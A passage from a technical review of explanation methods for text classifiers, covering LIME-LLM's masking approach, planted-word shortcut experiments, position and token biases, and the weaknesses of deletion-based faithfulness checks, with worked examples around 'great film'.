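2. Write exactly one text for each mask. The kept words must be copied verbatim, and the language model fills the other positions so that the sentence reads naturally.
3. For some variants, choose replacements that should preserve the label ("neutral infill"). For others, choose replacements that should change it ("boundary infill").
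4. Run the classifier on all the variants, weight them by their closeness to the original and fit a linear surrogate to the masks, as LIME does.

The second step, called the "Single Mask-Single Sample" protocol, prevents the language model from rewording the parts of the text that should stay unchanged in a variant.

Closeness is the average of two similarities, one based on shared words and one based on meaning, as measured by embeddings. Neither is reliable alone. For example, counting shared words would rate "great disappointment" as closer to "great film" than "superb movie" is, even though "superb movie" means nearly the same as "great film" and "great disappointment" means the opposite.

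With good masks, the method works well on the invented example. Suppose the four texts are "great film" (0.95), "great movie" (0.95), "dull film" (0.08) and "dull movie" (0.07). If the texts are weighted equally, the surrogate gives "great" about 0.88 and "film" 0.005. The score for "film" falls from 0.20 under leave-one-out because every comparison text now contains a suitable noun, as with BERT's replacements.

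### Two measures of agreement

The developers tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers using 150 texts, 50 from each of three collections. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, HateXplain contains social media posts labelled for hate speech, and CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The developers compared each method's scores with rationales, using two measures that give high scores for different things.

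The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen rationale word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5 on average. The area under the precision-recall curve depends much more on the top of the ranking. A common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking, note at each rationale word what share of the words so far belong to the rationale, and average these shares.

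A 20-word sentence might have three words in its rationale, the average number for SST-2. One explanation might rank those three words 1st, 2nd and 15th, and another might rank them 4th, 5th and 6th.

| Ranks of the rationale words | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 15 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The second explanation has the better ROC area because it places no rationale word far down the list. But its three most highlighted words are all outside the rationale, so a reader would see "film" and "was" in the strongest colours. The precision-recall area is therefore more informative than the ROC area for studying why neutral words are highlighted.

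These are the published results, with the ROC area first and the precision-recall area second:

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
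| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC area on all three collections. On SST-2, its lead over integrated gradients is only 0.016, which could easily be due to chance with 50 sentences. LIME-LLM needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas integrated gradients needs access to its internals.

LIME-LLM scores lower on precision-recall than Partition SHAP and integrated gradients on SST-2, the only sentiment dataset of the three. It scores about the same as integrated gradients on HateXplain and higher than every other method on CoLA.

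LIME's area of 0.255 on CoLA is far below the 0.5 or so that it would get if the variants contained no signal, which means it consistently ranked rationale words below the others. The developers attribute the low score to a lack of signal, because deletions make every sentence ungrammatical, but that would not explain a score so far below 0.5. Reversing LIME's scores would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM on both.

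One possible cause is a mix-up about which class the scores refer to. If LIME's scores always referred to "positive", they would rank the words of positive reviews correctly and those of negative reviews backwards, so its results on SST-2 would average out near 0.5. On CoLA, where most of the annotated sentences are unacceptable, scores for "acceptable" would be backwards nearly everywhere. This is a guess that the published figures can't confirm. Until someone explains the reversal, the reported improvement over LIME of 34 to 135 percent is hard to trust. Pham and colleagues had found no such improvement when they used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's samples.

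LLiMe's score of 0.439 on SST-2 does not confirm that free paraphrasing confounds the surrogate, although LIME-LLM's developers say it does. The two methods differ in other ways too, and confounding alone should not push a ranking below chance. On HateXplain, LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

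### How fluent text spreads importance

The developers attribute the weaker precision-recall result on SST-2 to the need to keep the text fluent. This often means replacing an entire phrase, which spreads the importance over all the words in it, whereas gradient methods can give all the importance to one word, such as "bad". They call this an intrinsic trade-off between natural text and sparse scores.

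A remedy for broken text can itself cause leakage. Someone who wants to turn "a great film about grief" into a negative review might well write "a tedious slog about grief". That reads better than "a tedious film about grief", but it replaces "film" together with "great", so the surrogate again has trouble separating their effects. The rule about masks allows this because it guarantees only that the kept words stay the same and doesn't limit the change to one word.

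Asking for a particular label can make matters worse. Suppose a mask keeps "great" and replaces "film", and the language model has to make the result negative. It can hardly do so without a noun like "disappointment". The variants might then be:

| Text | Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "great film" | both | 0.95 |
| "great book" | "great" | 0.95 |
| "great disappointment" | "great" | 0.05 |
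| "dull film" | "film" | 0.08 |

With equal weights, the surrogate now gives "great" 0.87 and "film" 0.45, more than twice what "film" gets from leave-one-out. Without the third text, "film" would score 0. BERT caused a similar problem by chance when it replaced "film" in "good film, but very glum" with "idea", but here the instruction requires such a word. The weighting should help a little, since "great disappointment" is far from the original in meaning.

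We don't know how often this happens in practice. The developers' explanation predicts that the wrongly highlighted words on SST-2 were in the same phrases as the rationale words, but they did not check this. Their results on CoLA, where LIME-LLM had the best area under the precision-recall curve, suggest that the trade-off is less general than they say. A surrogate fitted to so few texts will also have noisy weights, which could put neutral words near the top of the list even without spreading.

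### Twenty variants for a twenty-word sentence

A linear surrogate for a sentence of 20 different words has 21 unknowns, one weight for each word plus a constant. Twenty variants and the original text provide at most 21 independent equations, and fewer if some masks are redundant. The penalty on large weights still produces an answer, but any two words that the masks always keep or replace together get the same score.

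Other methods use far more variants, such as LIME's default of 5,000. Cai and colleagues tried between 100 and 1,600 variants for XPROB and found that quality rose quickly up to about 400 and slowly after that. Their surrogates also had to handle the new words in the variants, so LIME-LLM probably needs fewer than 400. Carefully chosen masks are also more informative than random ones. Leave-one-out needs only 20 runs for a 20-word sentence because each run tests only one word.

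The number is small mostly to save time. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls to a language model for the same texts and took 11 hours.

### Whose idea of importance?

In LIME-LLM, the language model chooses masks based on hypotheses about which words matter, instead of at random, so more of the samples test words that look important. The method needs fewer samples when the classifier relies on the words that the language model picks. But people often want an explanation because they suspect that the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, which the language model may overlook.

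The newsgroup classifier described earlier had learned to treat "Posting" as a sign of atheism. A language model used to find evidence of a religious topic might never replace that word. If all 20 variants contain "Posting", the surrogate cannot separate its effect from the constant, and the penalty sets its score to 0. The explanation would look cleaner than LIME's but would miss the classifier's fault. The same could happen with "film" if a classifier had learned to score it higher than "movie". A low score for a neutral word is therefore informative only if the masks replaced that word often enough to test its effect, and users would need to see the masks to check this.

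This bias raises agreement with the rationales, so comparing the scores with them does not detect it. A language model could do well on SST-2 by picking out sentiment words without consulting the classifier, but the published comparison does not include that baseline. Adding it would show how much of the 0.681 comes from the classifier's behaviour and how much from the language model's own selection of sentiment words.

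The way the rationales were made makes this worry more serious. Only those for HateXplain began as human annotations, although the developers describe all of them that way. For SST-2 and CoLA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the words, and two people then checked a subset of its work in the test sets (195 sentences from SST-2 and 51 from CoLA). On a small set of SST-2 sentences that people had marked, the chosen prompt found 77 percent of the human-marked words, and 58 percent of the words it picked matched the human marks. People who check a list may also accept words that they wouldn't have marked themselves.

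So one Claude model drafted the SST-2 rationales and a later one wrote the variants. This connection can't fully explain the good result, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash did equally well, scoring 0.682. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored only 0.578, below the 0.665 of integrated gradients. With the same classifier each time, changing the language model changed the score by about 0.10, far more than LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients. The developers nonetheless present these figures as evidence that the method is robust.

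They also say that averaging the two similarities consistently improves the results, but their figures don't support this. On SST-2, embeddings alone did better than the average (0.697 against 0.681), and on CoLA, shared words alone did better (0.622 against 0.598). The average did best only on HateXplain.

Comparing explanations with human rationales would measure only plausibility, even if the rationales were perfect. The developers acknowledge that agreement with people was their main objective, although they also describe the results as showing "faithfulness". A removal test would check faithfulness more directly, but a test that replaces words could favour LIME-LLM, as it favoured input marginalisation.

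## Testing whether the classifier really uses the neutral word: planted-word experiments

Researchers can test an explanation by planting a word. They alter the training data so that this word decides the label, confirm that the classifier has learned the rule, and then check whether the explanation ranks the word first. This avoids the problems of two other tests. Comparing an explanation with human rationales cannot show which words a classifier uses, and removal tests tend to favour explanation methods that change the text in the same way as the test.

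### Building in a known answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, start from a review sentence in which four common methods disagreed about the name "eastwood". One method ranked it highest, two ranked it lowest and one put it in the middle. Nobody could say which was right, because nobody knew whether the classifier used the name. They therefore created classifiers for which they did know the answer:

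1. Copy some of the training texts, insert artificial tokens at random positions, and let the tokens decide each copy's label.
2. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20 percent larger, and train a classifier on the mixture.
3. Train a second classifier on the original data alone.
4. Test both classifiers on new texts that all contain planted tokens.
5. Explain the first classifier's predictions and see how highly the planted tokens rank.

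The fourth step shows that the classifier relies on the tokens. Classifiers trained on the mixture labeled at least 99.7 percent of these texts correctly. Those trained on the original data got 50 percent right, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. On ordinary texts, the planted rules lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. In the single-token rule, one special token makes the label positive and another makes it negative. In the token-in-context rule, those tokens count only if a third special token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and whichever comes first determines the label.

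They tested an LSTM and a BERT model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, on longer film reviews and on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Of the explanation methods they compared, only LIME removes words. The others use gradients, and one of them scores each word by the length of its gradient. The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens. Precision is calculated on the top word for the single-token rule and on the top two words for the other rules. The three numbers in each cell are for the Treebank, the longer reviews and the comments, in that order.

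| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |

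LIME nearly always found a single planted token but often missed one of a pair. Gradient length did extremely well on BERT and badly on the LSTM, so a good result on one classifier is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

These LIME results come from 3,000 samples per text, with an unknown-word token replacing each removed word. For BERT on the Treebank, precision on the token-in-context rule was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because BERT's training data for this task contained unknown-word tokens but no masks. Deleting the words was worse on average than replacing them with either token.

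### Why a method can pass and still leak

The single-token test detects when an explanation misses a neutral word the classifier uses, but not when it also highlights nearby words the classifier doesn't use. A method that averages over windows assigns some of the planted token's importance to the words beside it, but still passes because the planted token ranks first.

For the two-token rules, a precision of 0.59 means that the top two places held, on average, about 0.8 words that didn't determine the label. Leakage could explain this if those words were next to a planted token, but noise would be more likely if they were scattered through the text. Bastings and colleagues don't report the words' positions.

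Under the token-in-context rule, a high score for the context token is correct, even though that token doesn't point to either class by itself and only allows another token to count. "Film" has a similar role in "great film" if it resolves the ambiguity of "great", but a human annotator would probably not mark it.

To measure leakage, researchers would have to score the words around the planted token, then move the token elsewhere in the same text and score those words again. One set of scores isn't enough, because a classifier that follows the planted rule may still react slightly to "awful" or "great". If a word's score rises only when the planted token is beside it, the explanation leaks. The classifiers of Bastings and colleagues would suit this test, since the tokens were inserted at random positions during training.

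None of the planted-word studies described here makes that measurement, though some include other controls. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) planted truly neutral words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random, so an explanation that highlights them is wrong even if it looks sensible.

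When the deciding articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9 percent of a network's total attention weight, and the uninformative articles received 5.9 percent, although each group made up about 4 percent of the words. The results varied greatly between training runs. For text, Zhou and colleagues tested only attention weights and systems that select words before classifying them, so the experiment provides no evidence about word removal.

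In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, a cue closer to what a real classifier might learn. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. Although only 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained planted names, a GPT-2 classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent when the name from the negative reviews replaced the original actor's name.

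They then put either the bad actor's name or a random name in the same place in 1,000 positive reviews and compared the importance scores. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The random name controls for the word itself by showing how much importance any name would get in that position, but it doesn't control for the neighbouring words.

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to counting false highlights. The researchers wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, and trained BERT models to tell the versions apart. The versions differ only in the changed words, such as "she" and "her". The researchers measured the share of all importance that falls on those words, so every highlight elsewhere lowers the score.

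When only the words for a sentence's subject changed, most methods stayed below 25 percent. The classifiers may have used some of the other words, because BERT had already learned to associate gender with particular roles or names, so less of the importance may be misplaced than it appears. The measure also counts misplaced importance the same whether it falls next to "she" or ten words away.

The adjective-noun test by Cai and colleagues measured the score of a neutral neighbour, but a noun that the classifier scores close to 0.5 on its own may still affect the classifier's output when it appears beside an adjective.

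### Preferences for certain positions and words

A neutral word can also get a high score without any strong word nearby. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for this by training classifiers on data with nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They trained ten BERT and ten ModernBERT classifiers on each of three such datasets, and all performed at about chance level.

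They recorded only the top-ranked token in each explanation. Over many texts, an unbiased method should rank every position and every kind of token first about equally often. Partition SHAP and LIME remove words, while the other four methods use gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and versions of both multiplied by the input.

Kamp and colleagues compared the resulting distributions using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They used it to compare classifiers trained with different random seeds, each method with an even spread, and each method with the other methods.

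All the methods showed some preference, which depended on the classifier. On sequences of 18 different punctuation marks and similar symbols, the average position bias was 0.30 for BERT and 0.06 for ModernBERT, but the bias towards particular tokens was 0.19 for BERT and 0.29 for ModernBERT. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias. With BERT on sequences of full stops and commas, its position bias reached 0.53, compared with 0.23 for LIME.

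The method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons of position and in four of the six comparisons of token type. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, though, because if most methods are close to an even spread, the one furthest from it will also be far from them. Four of the six methods are also closely related, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

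The natural part of the study used real sentences about causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders, so an explanation that always picks the strongest sentence would pick each position equally often. The classifiers were almost perfect, with F1 above 0.98, but BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, particularly in non-causal texts. On causal texts, ModernBERT's bias was only 0.01 with LIME but 0.11 with Partition SHAP.

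These results show that "film" could be highlighted partly because of its position, so a user should test it in other positions before attributing the highlight to leakage from "great". They don't measure leakage between neighbours, because the artificial data contained no important word from which importance could leak.

### When the check shares the fault

Most studies don't plant anything. They delete the words an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the usual definition of this check, called comprehensiveness. With R for the highlighted words,

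comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R)

A large drop counts as a good result. The companion check, sufficiency, measures how much the prediction falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so a small drop is good. Both checks are still common, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to study language models with some of their attention layers removed.

Suppose an explanation highlights only "film" in "great film". Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's score when the highlighted word is removed, here from 0.95 for "great film" to 0.75 for "great". That drop of 0.20 is also the leave-one-out score for "film". If the 0.75 is wrong because "great" is a strange text on its own, the same wrong number both produces the highlight and appears to confirm it. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a deletion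 check is itself an explanation method, and that with a single word it is leave-one-out.

Neither check penalises an unnecessary "film" beside "great". Deleting "great" lowers the probability by 0.45, whether or not "film" is deleted too. Highlighting "film" too even improves the sufficiency score, because keeping only "great" lowers the probability by 0.20, while keeping both words leaves it unchanged.

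To the two methods that Pham and colleagues had compared, Ju and colleagues added HEDGE, which scores a phrase after replacing all the other words with padding. By making the check resemble each method in turn, they could make any of the three win on a BERT classifier for the Treebank. Higher numbers are better:

| Method | Delete the top words | Replace them using BERT | Pad the unimportant words |
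|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) criticise a version of the test that masks the highest-ranked words one after another until the label changes. In their example, a classifier labelled "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 0.99. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 0.72, but masking the next two words, which left only "words", raised it to 0.95. The label never changed, so the explanation would get the worst possible score even though it had found "beautiful".

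They also compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic comments that were almost equally accurate. When words were removed, BERT's label never changed for 9 percent of the texts, while RoBERTa's never changed for 86 percent. Most comments in that collection are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. A classifier that keeps its label on such a comment is arguably behaving well, but it scores worse on this check.

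Crothers and colleagues found that masking as few as two important words in a short review could produce internal values far from those of ordinary reviews. They conclude that masking tests cannot be used to compare different classifiers but can still be used to compare explanations of the same one. Even the second use seems doubtful here, because two explanations of one classifier lead to different masked texts. If the classifier misreads "great" without a noun, the explanation that highlights "film" will score better than it should.

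Masks can disturb a general chat model even more than deletion does. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* reports that masking made between 86 and 98 percent of news texts out-of-distribution for the Gemma model trained to follow instructions, but at most 1.5 percent for the Gemma model trained on the task.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a different fault, in a softer check that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and otherwise sets its vector to zero. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and so preserves the prediction better. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the sufficiency version of the check, while the standard gradient methods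 kept about 20 words and got less than 0.09.

Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that

average of sᵢ^α = π

where sᵢ is the score of word i and π is the share of words to keep. They repeat the check for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. Suppose one explanation gives "great" and "film" 0.9 each, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With π = 0.5, the first explanation's scores both become 0.5, while the second's stay as they are. Highlighting an extra neutral word no longer preserves more text, and it now reduces the chance of keeping "great".

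After this correction, random scores had the lowest sufficiency result of the nine methods on those film reviews. The removal version was less convincing because random scores got the best result, 0.466, on Treebank sentences with a Mistral model. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs are still unlike natural text. Equalising the amount of remaining text makes the comparison fairer, but the classifier still receives "great" next to an empty vector.

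### Checking one suspicious "film"

Someone with a finished classifier can't plant a word in its training data, but can apply the same reasoning to one highlight. Suppose leave-one-out has given "film" 0.20 in "great film". Four changes help to find the cause:

1. Swap "film" for several other words that fit, such as "movie", "story" and "book".
2. Swap "great" for a neutral word such as "new", and remove "film" again.
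3. Put "film" in a neutral sentence, such as "The film lasts two hours", and compare the output with that for "The show lasts two hours".
4. Score "film" in the original text again using deletion, a mask token and likely replacements.

The likely results depend on the cause:

| Cause | Other nouns beside "great" | "New" instead of "great" | Neutral sentence | Removal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
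| The classifier misreads the broken text | Output stays near 0.95 | Score may shrink or stay | No difference | Score depends on how the method fills the gap |
| "Great" needs a noun | Output stays near 0.95 | Score vanishes | No difference | High with a gap, near zero with replacements |
| The classifier uses "film" | Output falls | Score usually remains | "Film" raises the output | High with all three |

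If the original highlight came from a method that removes several adjacent words at once, the user should first repeat the analysis removing one word at a time. If the neutral word's score disappears, it was due to averaging over windows.

Testing a word with only one replacement is not enough, because the result can depend on the replacement. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) measured the effects of replacing 12 words in each of several hundred prompts, mostly for retrieval and question answering. When the measurements were repeated with different random replacements, the two rankings of the words correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. If replacing "film" with "movie" lowers the classifier's output but replacing it with "story" or "book" doesn't, the classifier has probably learned something about "movie" rather than "film". A replacement like "disappointment" is useless for this test because it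 changes the sentiment.

The second change is easier to interpret in log-odds. In probabilities, "film" could seem to matter more beside "new" because the output is closer to 0.50 there, even if its effect on the log-odds was constant. If "film" keeps its score in "new film", removing another neutral word from the full sentence can test whether the classifier reacts to any missing word. A similar drop would suggest that it does.

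A difference in the neutral sentence is good evidence that the classifier uses "film". Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the classifier may have learned to use "film" only beside an opinion word. In that case, swapping "film" for other nouns beside "great" is a better test. Trying "film" near the beginning and the end of the neutral sentence shows whether its position matters.

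The first two causes in the table are the hardest to tell apart, since the classifier might misread every kind of gap in the same way. Testing a complete sentence that has no noun for the thing under review, such as "It was great", can help. If it gets 0.95, "great" doesn't need such a noun, and the 0.75 for "great" alone was probably a reaction to the fragment. If it also gets about 0.75, the interaction is more likely to be real.

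Causes can also combine. Suppose "great movie", "great story" and "great book" all get 0.80, while "great" alone still gets 0.75. Leave-one-out gives "film" 0.20. Of that, 0.15 comes from the choice of "film" over other nouns, which the classifier really uses. The other 0.05 comes from having a noun there at all, or from the effect of the gap on the classifier.
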